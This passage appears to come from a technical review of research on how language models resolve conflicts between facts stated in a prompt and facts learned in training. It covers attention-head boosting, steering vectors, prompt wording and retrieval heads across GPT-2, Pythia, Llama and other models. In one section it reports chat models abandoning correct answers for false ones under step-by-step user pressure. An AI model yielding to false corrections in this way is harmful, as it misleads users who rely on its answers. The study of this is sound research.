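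Rescaling was much less effective at increasing memory answers. Boosting L15H7 raised them from 43% to 50%, and scaling a context-favouring head negatively raised them by about 6 points. Boosting the context-favouring head raised context answers by about 12 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention alone may not be enough to bring out the memory answer because models store much of their factual knowledge in MLPs.

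The negative factor makes the 88% harder to interpret. A factor of zero would remove the head's contribution, but a factor of −0.7 makes the head subtract 70% of what it normally adds. The result therefore combines the loss of the head's support for the memorized answer with a push against that answer. Yu and colleagues also selected the head by a logit difference, so L15H7 may normally lower "London" rather than raise "Warsaw". In that case, reversing its sign would turn it into a head that copies "London", which would help explain why the edit is so effective.

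They examined the head's value and output matrices and found that L15H7 mainly handles geographical words, so they see it as a store of one kind of knowledge rather than a general switch for truthfulness. Consistent with this, when they rescaled the same head by the same factor on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the model gave fewer context and memory answers and more invalid ones.

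Within the capitals task, however, scaling L15H7 by −0.7 removed the unmodified model's tendency to give more memory answers for countries that appeared often in its training data. This tendency persisted when Yu and colleagues boosted the context-favouring head. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the behavioural tests on 31 models but studied the internal mechanism with the logit lens rather than head scaling.

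Yu and colleagues also stress how small their change is, which they say affects 0.00001% of the model's parameters. Like the count of attention weights, this figure depends on what is counted. The intervention itself changes no parameters. A head of this size has about a million parameters in its query, key, value and output matrices, or 0.07% of the model's total.

### Heads that switch roles

Pruning memory heads or context heads assumes that a head favours the same source, memory or context, in every prompt. Li and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2b with questions about capitals. The prompts contained either no false statement, one false sentence (as in the iPhone prompt), or a paragraph elaborating the falsehood. They removed components one at a time and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

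Removing almost any component made the memory answer less likely in prompts without a conflict and more likely in the prompts with a false paragraph. Removing the component made the memory answer more likely in all three kinds of prompt for only 6 of the model's 26 attention modules and one of its 26 MLPs, and for no complete layer.

The effect of a single head could even reverse. The table shows the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer after one false sentence.

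| Head removed | Change with one false sentence | Change with a false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| L8H0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| L15H6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| L9H3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| L13H5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

L9H3 and L13H5 worked against the context answer in the short prompts and in favour of it in the long ones. Li and colleagues chose these heads for their large effects in the short prompts, so one would expect smaller effects in other prompts, but hardly reversals this large. They conclude that a head's role depends on what it receives from earlier layers.

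The effects of individual interventions also were not additive. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the memory answer had an average probability of 0.03. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it to only 0.14, although removing each of the ten alone had helped.

Li and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a theoretical model that has two layers and one head in each. The first head marks every token with the identity of the token before it. The second head, reading from the last position, can attend either to the stated answer, which it finds through that mark, or to the subject. Its attention scores for the two are $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the strengths with which it writes the corresponding answers are $C_3$ and $C_4$. The model gives the memory answer if

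$$e^{C_1} C_3 < e^{C_2} C_4$$

The same head thus produces both answers, reading one from the attribute position and the other from the subject position. When the context answer has the higher score, removing either head appears to weaken it. But without the first head, the second can no longer locate the stated answer and attends to the subject instead, so it now promotes the memorized answer. Removing both heads therefore removes the component that would have recalled the fact.

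Their method, JuICE (Just Run Twice), aims to avoid this problem. In a first run, it stores the outputs of a few selected heads. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of them, with a negative factor for heads that it should counteract. The correction reflects what each head did in the unmodified model, not what it does after earlier edits have changed its input. Li and colleagues use only four examples to select heads that help in every kind of prompt, and choose the scaling factors on validation data.

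They compared the methods on six topics, using only questions about capitals to choose the heads. These are the average percentages of correct answers from memory in Gemma-2b.

| Method | No conflict | One false sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| PH3, heads chosen from 200 examples | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Li and colleagues' method in a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
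| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

Running the model twice accounts for 16 to 21 points of the gain in the two conflict conditions. Pruning also lowered Gemma's recall accuracy by 17 points when there was no conflict. In Llama 2 7B, however, PH3 nearly matched JuICE with one false sentence (82.0% against 82.5%) and fell clearly behind only with false paragraphs (54.5% against 83.0%). Removing a fixed set of heads can therefore work well for the kind of conflict that Ortu and colleagues studied, even if it fails when the context is more persuasive.

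These findings also limit what we can infer from the boosting experiment, because all of Ortu and colleagues' prompts state the false answer in one short sentence. L10H7 and L11H10 may play the same role in longer contexts, but the margins from these short prompts do not establish that.

### Why copying may be easier to induce than recall

Farahani and colleagues compared the two directions while varying the token position. They used Gemma 2 2B, T5Gemma 2B and OLMo 2 1B. To obtain their steering vector, they collected 7,642 data points in which the same false answer appears in two contexts. One context asserts it, as in "Elkhorn Ridge is located in the continent of Americas", and the other mentions "Americas" in an unrelated sentence about heirloom seeds. They averaged the internal vectors for each kind of context at one layer and position, took the difference, and added a multiple of it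 during later runs:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{unrelated}} - \bar{x}_{\text{asserted}}, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model treat the stated answer as irrelevant and recall the fact. A negative $\alpha$ should make it copy.

Inducing copying required only $\alpha = -3$, barely affected fluency, and worked at the attribute, subject and last positions. Inducing recall required $\alpha = 30$, made the output less fluent, and worked only at the attribute position. There, the added vector reduced attention to the stated answer in later layers. Attention to the subject increased, and the true answer overtook the false one. At the other two positions, the model copied less but did not recover the fact. Farahani and colleagues describe copying as the reactivation of a readily available process, and recall as the suppression of a dominant signal.

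They argue that the last position is too late for restoring recall because the model has already accepted the context by then. Ortu and colleagues' experiment shows that this isn't true of every intervention. Their boosts change only the information that attention brings to the last position, in the last two of GPT-2's twelve layers, and still produce memory answers in half of the prompts. However, both successful edits target the stated answer. One disrupts the vector at "Google", and the other makes two heads at the last position attend to that vector more strongly.

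The difference in strength between −3 and 30 is only approximate, since Farahani and colleagues tested only strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100. Multiplying the vector by 30 might also make the stated answer unreadable, so the model would have to answer from memory instead of copying. Adding a random vector of the same size at the same position would help show whether this is happening or whether the original vector specifically signals that the context is irrelevant.

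The two directions were also tested under unequal conditions. The instructions told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there and to use their own knowledge only if it wasn't, so steering towards copying followed the instructions, while steering towards recall went against them. Farahani and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have shaped the result. They also used different contexts, trying to restore recall against ones that asserted the false answer but inducing copying from vague ones, such as a note that official logs include an entry for that answer.

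On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, the highest share of exactly correct answers in Gemma 2 was 66% for restored recall and 34% for induced copying, according to a figure caption, though the paper's text and captions disagree on some of these scores. Copying is therefore "easier" only in the sense that it can be induced with a smaller change, at more positions and with less damage to the output.

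Yu and colleagues' results show the same asymmetry in another model, where the same head produced a gain of 60 points towards context and 7 towards memory. Li and colleagues' results do not show this asymmetry. In Gemma-2b, JuICE raised the share of answers from memory from 0.2% to 73.4% when the prompt contained a false paragraph, and it did so by rescaling whole heads, without singling out the attribute position. How hard it is to restore recall seems to depend considerably on the method and on how many heads or layers it can adjust at once.

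## How the wording of the prompt and the choice of facts change the results

The boosting experiment used one sentence pattern and facts from one dataset, and both choices affect the results. In GPT-2 small, most of the memory answers that appear after boosting come from prompts in which the subject's name contains the answer. Replacing the repeated sentence with a question raises the share of memory answers about as much as boosting does.

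### Answers inside the subject's name

In 62.3% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject's name contains the memory answer, as "Honda Aviator" does. When Campregher and colleagues boosted L10H7 and L11H10 by a factor of 10, the model gave the memory answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others. By these percentages, about 84% of the memory answers after boosting came from prompts whose subject contains the answer.

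This weakens the evidence that the subject position supplies a remembered fact in GPT-2 small. The high early logit that Ortu and colleagues found there may reflect only the token "Honda". The last position could copy that token from the subject, much as it copies "Google" from the attribute position, so the answer would come from the text of the prompt rather than from knowledge learned in training.

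When a product's name contains the answer, GPT-2 may copy it from the name, but it may also have learned who makes the Aviator. Invented products would help separate these explanations. If the model answered "Honda" as readily for a made-up "Honda Tarvel" as for a real product, it would not need a stored fact about the product.

Boosting also has some effect when the subject doesn't contain the answer. The unboosted model gave only 412 memory answers in total, so its rate on the 3,771 prompts of this kind was at most 11%. Boosting at least doubled that rate. In Pythia-6.9B, whose dataset has only 2,855 prompts with the answer in the subject, boosting raised the rate of memory answers on the remaining prompts from about 30% to about 40%.

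Researchers knew about this problem before studies of token positions began. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, examined LAMA, a benchmark that tests factual knowledge with fill-in-the-blank questions. They deleted every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as one asking who makes the Apple Watch. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. The accuracy of BERT, an early language model, fell from 29.2% to 22.3%.

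A name can also suggest an answer without containing it. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. When Poerner and colleagues also removed questions that a model could answer from such associations, accuracy fell to 20.2%.

The early studies of recall from memory have a similar weakness. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that Meng and colleagues had used and that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that the model probably completes 510 of them using shortcuts, such as a name that hints at the answer. Using Wikipedia page views as a guide, they also flagged 365 facts as too obscure for the model to have memorised. The two groups may overlap, so adding them could count some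 prompts twice.

Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for recall, shortcuts and guesses, and ran causal tracing on each. The shortcut prompts were about invented people, so the model cannot have memorised facts about them. For the recall set, they kept only prompts about well-known subjects that the model answered correctly and consistently, with no sign of a shortcut. The middle MLPs at the last subject token were again critical for recall, but the late MLPs at the last position were critical for shortcuts and guesses. The early site that Meng and colleagues found therefore still appears when the facts are chosen more strictly, but it doesn't account for every correct completion.

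### Facts that GPT-2 could not recall

Dotsinski and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B recalls 9,137 of its 10,000 facts without the false statement, whereas GPT-2 small recalls only 5,179. For nearly half of GPT-2's prompts, the experiment therefore compared the false answer with a correct answer that the model would not have ranked first even without the false statement.

Dotsinski and colleagues drew their stricter set of 6,098 GPT-2 prompts from both models' datasets and also excluded prompts for which GPT-2 gave neither answer. On this set, boosting by a factor of 5 raised the number of memory answers from 304 (5% of prompts) to 2,722 (45%). The original rise was from 4% to 50%, so the filtering error explains little of the boosting result.

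Even with better filtering, some prompts still contain the answer in the subject's name. A model can complete these more easily, so selecting prompts that the model completes correctly tends to favour them. Campregher and colleagues suspect that this is why they are so common in GPT-2's dataset. Pythia-6.9B can recall more difficult facts, so its dataset depends less on them.

### Cars and computers compared with other topics

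The prompts are also concentrated in a few topics. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 categories with an automatic classifier. "Autos and Vehicles" and "Computers and Electronics" made up over half of the dataset. Nearly all the prompts in these two categories are about which company makes a product, and most of the product names begin with the company's name. Prompts in "Arts and Entertainment" tend to be about a celebrity's citizenship or a film's original language.

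In the logit lens results for cars, the memory answer scored highly at the subject, closely matching the original finding. For arts and entertainment, neither answer scored highly there. Dotsinski and colleagues concluded that the importance of the subject token in the original results is spurious and does not extend to prompts that don't give the answer away.

Boosting L10H7 and L11H10 by a factor of 5 made memory answers outnumber context answers only in the two large categories and "Internet and Telecom". In the other categories, the model still gave the context answer most of the time. The overall figure of 50% therefore depends heavily on the mix of topics.

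Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that different topics may rely on different attention heads. The heads with the largest contributions differed slightly in the less common categories. But the topics also differ in how often the subject contains the answer, and Campregher and colleagues' results differed by 48 percentage points when they split prompts by this alone. Comparing prompts within one category, with and without the answer in the subject, would show how much the topic itself matters.

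A second dataset gives only weak evidence. Dotsinski and colleagues took 8,346 prompts from MQuAKE, a collection of facts mostly about entertainment, sport and government. GPT-2 could recall only about 500 of them, and 228 remained after the last filter. Boosting had little effect in most categories. In "Computers and Electronics", memory answers rose from 2 to 8, but that category had only nine prompts.

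### Opening words and questions

All the original prompts begin with "Redefine:", which could be read as an instruction to accept the false statement. Dotsinski and colleagues expected the word to make no difference, because they thought GPT-2 was simply completing a repeated sentence. To test this, they replaced the opening word in their 6,098 prompts. In a separate test, they kept "Redefine:" but replaced the second sentence with a question, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:".

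The first two percentage columns below are published figures that include only outputs matching one of the two answers. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts and the size of each dataset.

| Prompt | Memory answers, not boosted | Memory answers, boosted | Boosted, as a share of all prompts | Boosted, outputs that are neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 4.98% | 46.15% | 44.6% | 199 |
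| "Assess" | 6.38% | 49.13% | 46.6% | 310 |
| "Validate" | 6.28% | 50.16% | 47.4% | 340 |
| "Verify" | 4.26% | 42.74% | 40.8% | 279 |
| "Fact Check" | 3.39% | 32.12% | 30.9% | 235 |
| "Review" | 1.90% | 30.83% | 29.9% | 181 |
| "Redefine", then a question | 49.8% | 94.02% | 63.5% | 1,403 |

Without boosting, the opening word changes the result by less than five points. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that "Assess" and "Validate" imply doubt about what follows, while "Review" and "Fact Check" often introduce an article that supports a claim. This explanation is speculative, and "Verify" fits it poorly because that word also implies doubt but produced fewer memory answers than "Redefine".

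With boosting, the gap between "Validate" and "Review" grows from 4 points to 19 because many more prompts are close to a tie between the context answer and the memory answer. Near a tie, a small change in the logits alters many more answers than it does in the unboosted model, where the context answer usually has a large lead. The wider gap therefore doesn't show that the opening word changes how well boosting works. The odds of a memory answer are about 3.5 times as high with "Validate" as with "Review" before boosting, and about 2.3 times as high after it.

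Campregher and colleagues tried other openings, including "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true". The important heads in GPT-2 kept favouring the same answer with each opening, though the strength of their contributions varied somewhat.

The question has a much larger effect. It raises memory answers from 4.98% to 49.8% without changing the model's internal computations, compared with 46.15% for boosting the original prompt. This is probably partly because the question makes induction harder, since the last token is now a colon, which did not come before "Google" earlier in the prompt. But GPT-2 still gives the context answer half the time, so it must have other ways of finding that answer.

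The 49.8% comes from a different set of facts, which limits the comparison. Dotsinski and colleagues added new prompts, kept only questions that GPT-2 answers correctly without the false statement, and then dropped those where the full prompt produced neither answer. Asking the same questions about the original facts could give a different percentage.

The 94.02% for boosting and the question together is too favourable because it leaves out the 1,403 outputs, about a third of the total, that were neither answer. The model gave the memory answer on 63.5% of all 4,329 prompts. Boosting reduced context answers by 1,996 but added only 593 memory answers, as one would expect if the two heads suppress the stated answer without helping the model recall the right one.

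### Changing the sentence structure

Campregher and colleagues also used statements rather than questions, but varied their form. Besides the plain pattern, they used "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google" and "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by Google". They combined these patterns in the first and second sentences and counted GPT-2's memory answers in 10,000 prompts.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Not boosted | Factor 5 | Factor 10 |
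|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| Plain | "Consider" | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 |
| "Consider" | Plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |
| "Many people know" | Plain | 1,928 | 6,988 | 3,817 |
| "Consider" | "Many people know" | 259 | 5,636 | 4,794 |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |
| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 |

Boosting raised the number of memory answers in every combination, so its effect isn't limited to the original wording. The best boost factor was 10 when both sentences had the same form and 5 when they differed. Campregher and colleagues attribute this difference to induction, which is stronger when the repetition is closer and so takes a larger boost to overcome.

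The unboosted counts support this explanation. Repeating the long "Many people know" pattern leaves only 10 memory answers, while repeating the shorter plain sentence leaves 412. Memory answers become much more common when a plain sentence follows one of the longer patterns, because the two then share only the words "was developed by".

Wording also affects the results in ways other than repetition. A plain sentence followed by "Consider" has the same short match as the reverse order but produces only 603 memory answers, compared with 2,186. The model completes "It was developed by" in the first order and "iPhone was developed by", with the subject's name directly before the relation, in the reverse order. Recall may be easier when the sentence to be completed contains the subject's name, although Campregher and colleagues did not test this.

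### Heads that depend on the kind of answer

Ortu and colleagues selected heads by their average contribution over the whole dataset. A head can favour the context answer for some prompts and the memory answer for others, and an average can hide this. Campregher and colleagues therefore sorted the prompts by the category of the subject and the answer, such as location, language or organisation, and measured each head's contribution within each category.

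In GPT-2 small, the size of the main heads' contributions varied by category, but each head favoured the same answer in all of them. Campregher and colleagues used equal groups of 124 prompts and found that changing the answer's category made far more difference than changing the subject's. This fits the earlier finding that these heads mainly read the stated answer rather than the subject.

Several heads in Pythia-6.9B are much more selective.

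| Head | Where it matters | Answer favoured |
|---|---|---|
| L16H17 | Organisations | Context |
| L19H31 | Locations and languages | Context |
| L20H18 | Locations and languages | Memory |
| L21H7 | Organisations | Memory |
| L24H5 | Locations and languages | Context for locations, memory for languages |

L24H5 has an average margin of only 0.03 logits, so it would rank low by average. But its margin has a standard deviation of 0.78, which means it often has a considerable effect on a single prompt. L18H10's margin also changes sign between categories, and its average is 0.00.

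To check whether the heads' weights reflect these categories, Campregher and colleagues split each head's combined value and output matrix into its strongest directions and translated these into words. For L20H18, the words clearly concern places and languages. For L24H5, almost all relate to English-speaking Commonwealth countries. The method is less convincing for L21H7, because the words concern food, clothing and hobbies even though the head matters for organisations.

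L20H18 is one of the three heads that Ortu and colleagues boosted in Pythia. It contributes little when the answer is an organisation, so boosting it may do little for prompts such as the one about the iPhone. Campregher and colleagues did not test boosting separately by category, so the size of any difference between categories is unknown.

### Similar answers

The similarity between the memory and context answers may also matter. Ortu and colleagues measured it with Word2Vec, an older method that gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways. They sorted the prompts by this similarity and divided them into ten groups of 1,000.

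The more similar the two answers were, the more often the models gave the memory answer. The effect was strongest in Pythia-6.9B, the largest model Ortu and colleagues tested, which gave the memory answer for almost 45% of the prompts in the most similar group, compared with 30% overall. They interpret this as confusion between the two answers.

But the groups may also differ in other ways. For example, pairs of car makers may be more similar than pairs of cities, and the subject in prompts about car makers often contains the memory answer. A better test would keep "iPhone was developed by" fixed and change only the stated company.

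Yu and colleagues came close to such a design by pairing each country with the capital of every other country. Pythia-1.4B gave the false capital stated in the prompt less often when that capital's name appeared frequently in its training data. The stated answer's frequency in the training data can therefore affect the results, and Ortu and colleagues' comparison did not separate this effect from that of similarity.

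### Phrasing and context in newer models

Wording also affects models other than GPT-2. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment in September 2026 on 31 models and added five other types of fact. In one test, they kept the false statement about a capital fixed and changed only how they asked for the true capital. Qwen3-14B never gave the memory answer with the original question-and-answer format, but gave it in 71% of cases with "The capital of Poland is" and in 95% when that sentence began with "Of course". (The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of phrasing as 80 percentage points, but the results show 95.) In the GPT-2 models, the same changes shifted the share of memory answers by only 7 to 16 points.

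Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model plain text, without the formatting that chat models normally receive. This makes the models easier to compare, but the chat models' percentages may not describe how they behave in ordinary use.

They also changed the context in several ways. The first result below covers all six types of fact, and the others cover capitals only.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on context answers |
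|---|---|
| A coherent passage of about 120 tokens elaborates the false statement | Rise in all 31 models, by 1 to 57 points |
| The prompt states the false answer twice | 85–97% in every Pythia model |
| The statement becomes a denial, as in "is not London" | 51% to 9% in Pythia-12B, 96% to 97% in Pythia-160M |
| About 128 tokens on plant cells separate the statement from the question | 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but a fall of 28 points in Qwen3-4B |

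Pythia-160M chooses "London" just as often when the prompt denies that London is the capital as when the prompt states that it is. This is the clearest evidence that a small model can copy an answer from the prompt regardless of what the sentence means.

When Fouilhé and colleagues moved the plant-cell text to before the false statement, so that the statement came directly before the question, context answers in Pythia-2.8B fell from 92.5% to 40.7%. The extra length alone therefore doesn't explain the rise. Neither does a tendency to copy the most recent statement, which would make context answers more common when the statement is closest to the question.

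### Well-known facts and instructions

How often a model answers from memory rather than from the context also depends on the type of fact. Averaged over the 31 models, the share of answers from memory ranged from 58% for official languages to 7% for company founders and headquarters. Some of the low rates reflect missing knowledge. Even when the prompt contained no false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any book's author, so they could not have answered those questions correctly from memory. For capitals and official languages, models of at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more.

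Yu and colleagues found more memory answers for countries that appear often in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues estimated this frequency from how common each country's name is in general text, and found clear support for the pattern in 17 of the 31 models. In Pythia-12B, memory answers rose from 11% for the least common tenth of countries to 75% for the most common tenth. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, frequency made almost no difference. Even rare countries may have appeared often enough in these two models' training data for the models to learn their capitals well, or general word frequency may be a poor guide to how often each country appeared in that data.

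*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, preprint, May 2026) offers another reason why studies disagree about well-known facts. It tested five chat models on 450 questions about obscure and popular subjects. When the prompt simply stated a false answer before the question, four of the models gave that answer at least 94% of the time, however popular the subject was.

The subject's popularity mattered more when the model first answered the question from memory and then received the false statement in the next turn. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the false answer for 95% of the obscure subjects and 72% of the popular ones. Llama 4 Maverick switched for 85% and 54%, respectively, and Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 95% regardless of popularity. The order of the conversation also mattered in *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026). Qwen 3.5 4B accepted false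 corrections 27.3 points more often when the pressure came step by step than all at once at the end.

The two-turn test does not isolate recall, because the model's first answer is now part of the prompt and the model could copy it. However, having the answer in the prompt isn't enough to make the model repeat it. When Jeripity Venkata put the earlier answer into a single message beginning "You said", GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98% of the time, compared with 84% in the two-turn version. The models also answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly without a document, so for obscure subjects, a switch may mean only that the model gave up a guess.

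Instructions had the largest effect in the study. In another test with 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata kept the false statement the same but changed which source the models were told to use. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave it in 6% of cases, Claude in 8%, Gemini in 12%, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. The prompt in this test did not contain the model's earlier answer, so the models could not have resisted the false answer by copying their earlier one.

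## Whether the results hold in other models

Most of the results on prompts that contradict memory come from GPT-2 small, and most of those on plain recall come from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Another model may share these results only in part. Four things could carry over:

- the role of a token position, for example the last subject token as the place where the model assembles facts about the subject
- the depth at which that position matters, best measured as a fraction of the model's layers
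- the identity of the attention heads that copy or suppress an answer
- the effect of an intervention, for example how many answers change when researchers boost two heads

Whether the same heads matter in other models has to be judged by a looser standard than the other results. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights would leave the model's computation unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect L10H7 in GPT-2 small to match L10H7 in Llama. Only models trained further from the same weights can share heads in the strict sense. For unrelated models, one can check whether a few heads do the same job at a similar depth.

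### Pythia-6.9B

Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the logit lens analysis in Pythia-6.9B on 10,697 iPhone-type prompts whose facts the model can recall, and found much of the same pattern as in GPT-2 small. Attention blocks contribute more than MLPs to the logit gap between the two answers, the influential heads attend to the attribute position, and the memory-favouring heads work by lowering the stated answer's logit. However, the margins are smaller and are spread over more layers, and more heads are involved.

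The main difference is at the subject position. In Pythia, the memory answer scores lower there than at the other positions Dotsinski and colleagues plotted, in every layer. It scores highest at the relation tokens of the first sentence, especially the last one, the "by" just before "Google". They point out that the original study's own Pythia results do not support the claim about the subject position either.

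As in GPT-2 small, the high score at "by" is expected because "Google" appears only after it. The lens shows where the prediction becomes visible, which may not be where the information came from. It can also miss information that a head's matrices would extract, because it applies the unembedding matrix directly. In Pythia-2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found heads that produce "Italy" from the vector at "Colosseum", so the subject position can supply an answer in this model family.

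Two differences would make the reading at the subject lower in Pythia than in GPT-2 even if both models recalled facts in the same way. The subject's name contains the answer far more often in GPT-2's dataset than in Pythia's. Pythia also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the lens is less likely to pick up the word "Honda" itself than it is in GPT-2.

The depth at which the two answers compete carries over better. In both models, most of the competition takes place in roughly the second half of the network. In Pythia, the first 17 or so of 32 layers have little effect on either answer's logit. In GPT-2 small, the two answers' logits separate clearly after the fifth of 12 layers.

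### Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model with 32 layers. As in Pythia, the memory answer appears at the end of the relation and the context answer at the attribute position, but the depth differs. The lens shows practically nothing for either answer in the first 15 layers. The logits rise slowly until layer 20 and only then begin to resemble Pythia's. The attention blocks and MLPs contribute very little to the gap between the answers until about layer 23.

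The last layer adds about half of each answer's final logit, which Dotsinski and colleagues find hard to explain. But this jump may matter little for the competition between the answers, because both share it.

Only one head, L27H20, clearly favours the context answer. Several heads favour the memory answer by small margins, and L28H15 and L31H14 have the largest. Dotsinski and colleagues switched L27H20 off and, in a separate run, multiplied the attention from L28H15 and L31H14 to the stated answer by 5. They describe both interventions as only mildly effective and report a rise in memory answers from 15% to 22%.

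The models start from different levels, so their changes in percentage points are hard to compare. Boosting multiplied the odds of a memory answer against all other outputs by about 24 in GPT-2 small, 2.3 in Pythia-6.9B and 1.6 in Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure, the effect shrinks mostly between GPT-2 small and Pythia. The prompts and the number of boosted heads also differ, so the ratios are only a rough guide.

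Replacing the repeated sentence with a question also changed Llama's internal readings less than GPT-2's. It lowered the final logit by about 20% in GPT-2 small and by less than 10% in Pythia and Llama. Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that larger models depend less on verbatim repetition.

### A weak lens or less specialised heads

Dotsinski and colleagues leave open whether the logit lens failed to find Llama's specialised heads or whether the model has fewer of them.

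A weak lens could well explain the lack of signal before layer 15, since the lens's reliability varies between models. Llama 3.1 8B, like Pythia, has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so the lens is less likely to detect the identity of "Google" in the early layers. Gupta and colleagues have already trained tuned lenses for Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, so this explanation would be easy to test.

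The lens explains the interventions' weak effects less well. All three heads are in the last five layers, where few layers remain between a head's output and the prediction. If these heads determined the answer, changing them should have had a larger effect. But they may be the wrong heads, because the lens would show a margin near zero for a head in layer 18 that only helps later heads find "Google". Switching off L27H20 may also understate its normal role if weaker suppression makes up for part of the loss, as it does in GPT-2.

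Other work suggests that models of this size have heads that control the choice. In Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues rescaled the whole outputs of heads that had proved effective in tests, which restored the memory answer for most prompts containing one false sentence. The difference from the 22% result could therefore come from how the heads were selected, how many were edited or how much of their output was edited, as well as from the model.

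The influential heads may also differ between prompts. Averaging over thousands of prompts would then hide their influence, as it does for Pythia's L24H5. Fouilhé and colleagues caution that, because heads can switch roles, intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards either source.

A direct test would cut the last position's connection to the stated answer in each of Llama's 1,024 heads in turn and record the change in the logit difference. A few heads should stand out if the lens missed them, but none should if the computation is spread across many heads.

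### Retrieval heads in several model families

Larger models do have specialised heads for at least one related task. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy information out of long documents. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question that only this sentence answers. A head copies a token if it attends most strongly to a token of the needle and the model generates that same token. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

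$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Here $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine of the ten tokens in a needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and counted a head as a retrieval head if its average score exceeded 0.1.

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in four model families (Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5 and Mistral), in models of 6 to 34 billion parameters and in Mixtral 8x7B. About 3–6% of the heads in each model passed the threshold, while 45–73% scored zero. When they masked the 50 strongest retrieval heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50. Masking the same number of random heads lowered the scores much less.

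The masking also hurts answers read from the prompt more than answers recalled from training. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It made little difference to general-knowledge questions that the model answered without writing out its reasoning.

The scores of individual heads in a base model and its descendants had a correlation above 0.8, whether developers had extended the context length, trained the model for chat or converted it into a mixture of experts. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1. Head numbers are arbitrary, so one would expect a low correlation even if all the families used heads of the same kind.

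These results weaken the idea that specialised heads disappear as models grow, but they do not show that Llama 3.1 8B resolves conflicts as GPT-2 does. Wu and colleagues made sure that the models could not answer from memory, so no remembered answer competed with the needle. The retrieval score also does not measure what a head writes. When GPT-2 answers "Google", a suppressing head that attends most to "Google" in the prompt would meet both conditions for copying, even though it lowers that word's score. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) raises the opposite concern, that the score may miss heads that retrieve information by meaning and help the model paraphrase it.

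The set of active heads also varies more than a single ranking suggests. Wu and colleagues found 12 heads in Llama 2 7B and 36 in Yi-6B that copied at least part of the needle in every context, while weaker heads responded only to certain tokens. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) identifies retrieval heads separately for each generated token and compares the heads active at a given step with the 20 that have the highest average scores. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was only 0.18 to 0.46, depending on the model. If the heads involved in conflicts between memory and context vary in the same way, boosting a fixed pair would miss many of the heads that matter for a given prompt.

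Models that process images are a closer parallel to the iPhone prompts, because the picture can contradict what the model learned in training. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports that a small set of heads in the upper layers resolves this conflict. Attention promotes the answer from the image and the MLPs promote the answer from memory, which resembles the division in GPT-2. But this study also used the logit lens to locate its heads, so its findings have the same uncertainty.

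### Recall without conflict in 17 models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, 2025) repeated the original experiments on plain recall in 17 models with 0.12 to 14 billion parameters. Besides GPT models, they tested Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and the DeepSeek-R1 distillations, which are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model. They used 100 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly.

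Causal tracing, the first test, showed an early site at the last subject token in all four model families. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs helped most to recover the correct answer. In Qwen models and their distillations, restoring early attention outputs also helped considerably.

A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but kept one component at its corrupted value, as Meng and colleagues had done. They targeted the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the recovery disappeared.

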